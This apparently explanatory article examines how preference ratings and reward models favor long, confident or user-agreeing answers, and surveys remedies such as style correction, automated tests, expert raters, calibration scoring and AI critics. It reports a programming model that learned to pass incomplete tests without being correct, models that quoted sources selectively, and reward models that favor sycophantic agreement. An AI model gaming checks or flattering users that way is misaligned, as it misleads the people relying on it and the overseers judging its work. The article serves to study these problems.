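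A leaderboard can correct for visible style by adding it to the logistic formula. If model X beats model Y in 60% of votes, for example, its lead is 0.41. But X writes longer answers, and a length difference of this size is estimated, from votes across all models, to add 0.3 to the lead. Subtracting this leaves X a lead of 0.11, or an expected 53% of votes if both models wrote answers of equal length.

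The correction treats extra length as having no value, so it is unfair to X if X writes more because it explains its answers better. It also covers only features that someone has measured. Words are easy to count, but invented statistics are hard to detect because they look much like real ones, and voters who can't check them will still reward them.

Attempts to remove reward models' preference for length have overcorrected in some cases. Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems and had a model pad them from about 170 words to nearly 480. An older reward model favored the padded solutions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this preference, were instead more likely to choose a short wrong solution over a long correct one.

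### Checks, experts and AI assistance

For some tasks, developers can check answers automatically instead of relying on raters to judge correctness. A proof checker can verify a formal proof, and a thorough set of tests can catch most errors in a program. A confident style doesn't help a wrong answer pass these checks.

If the check used in training is incomplete, a model can learn to pass it without getting the answer right. Wen and colleagues rewarded a programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. After training, one of its programs passed every test that a rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier model's program. The knee patient has no such tests for checking a choice of treatment.

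Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and paid raters but didn't test this. Experts will probably help most with established facts that laypeople can't check, such as whether two drugs interact. In the skin diagnosis experiment, physicians resisted convincing but wrong explanations that misled laypeople. Experts will help less when they have only a few minutes, or when the question is outside their field or unsettled within it.

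Adding lay raters may even make the result less accurate. If each of five independent raters has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer, the majority will choose it only 32% of the time.

Another remedy is to reward answers whose stated confidence matches their accuracy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a five-point grading scale that gives the lowest mark to an answer that is confident and entirely wrong, and a higher one to "I don't know". Scoring by squared distance, as with the stock forecasts, has a similar effect. Lower scores are better, and a model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.40 if it always claims to be certain and 0.24 if it says 60%. Both methods reward honesty about uncertainty only if the grader knows which answers are right. They can remove the advantage of false confidence on exam questions with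 an answer key, but on open questions a grader who can't spot a confident error will give it a high mark.

Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward models. They found a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. Each model still scored direct answers higher on questions it had got right, but now scored hedged answers higher on questions it had got wrong. The correction therefore uses information already in the reward model and doesn't add any. They didn't test whether a language model trained with the corrected rewards would hedge more appropriately.

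The same method failed for sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward models could otherwise get right, the models scored agreement with the user higher than the correct answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other problems. Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing agreement only when the user is wrong, but this requires first recognizing the user's mistake.

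A second AI model could help raters by criticizing the first model's answer or writing tests for it. This can remove the problem when it gives raters something they can check themselves. If the second model writes a test and the program fails it, the rater can see the failure without trusting either model. A quotation from a long passage also helps if the rater has time to find it and read the surrounding text. The surrounding text matters because the models in Wen and colleagues' study also quoted selectively. But if the second model only argues that the advice about cartilage is wrong, a lay rater must choose between two persuasive texts, much as the patient must choose between two surgeons.
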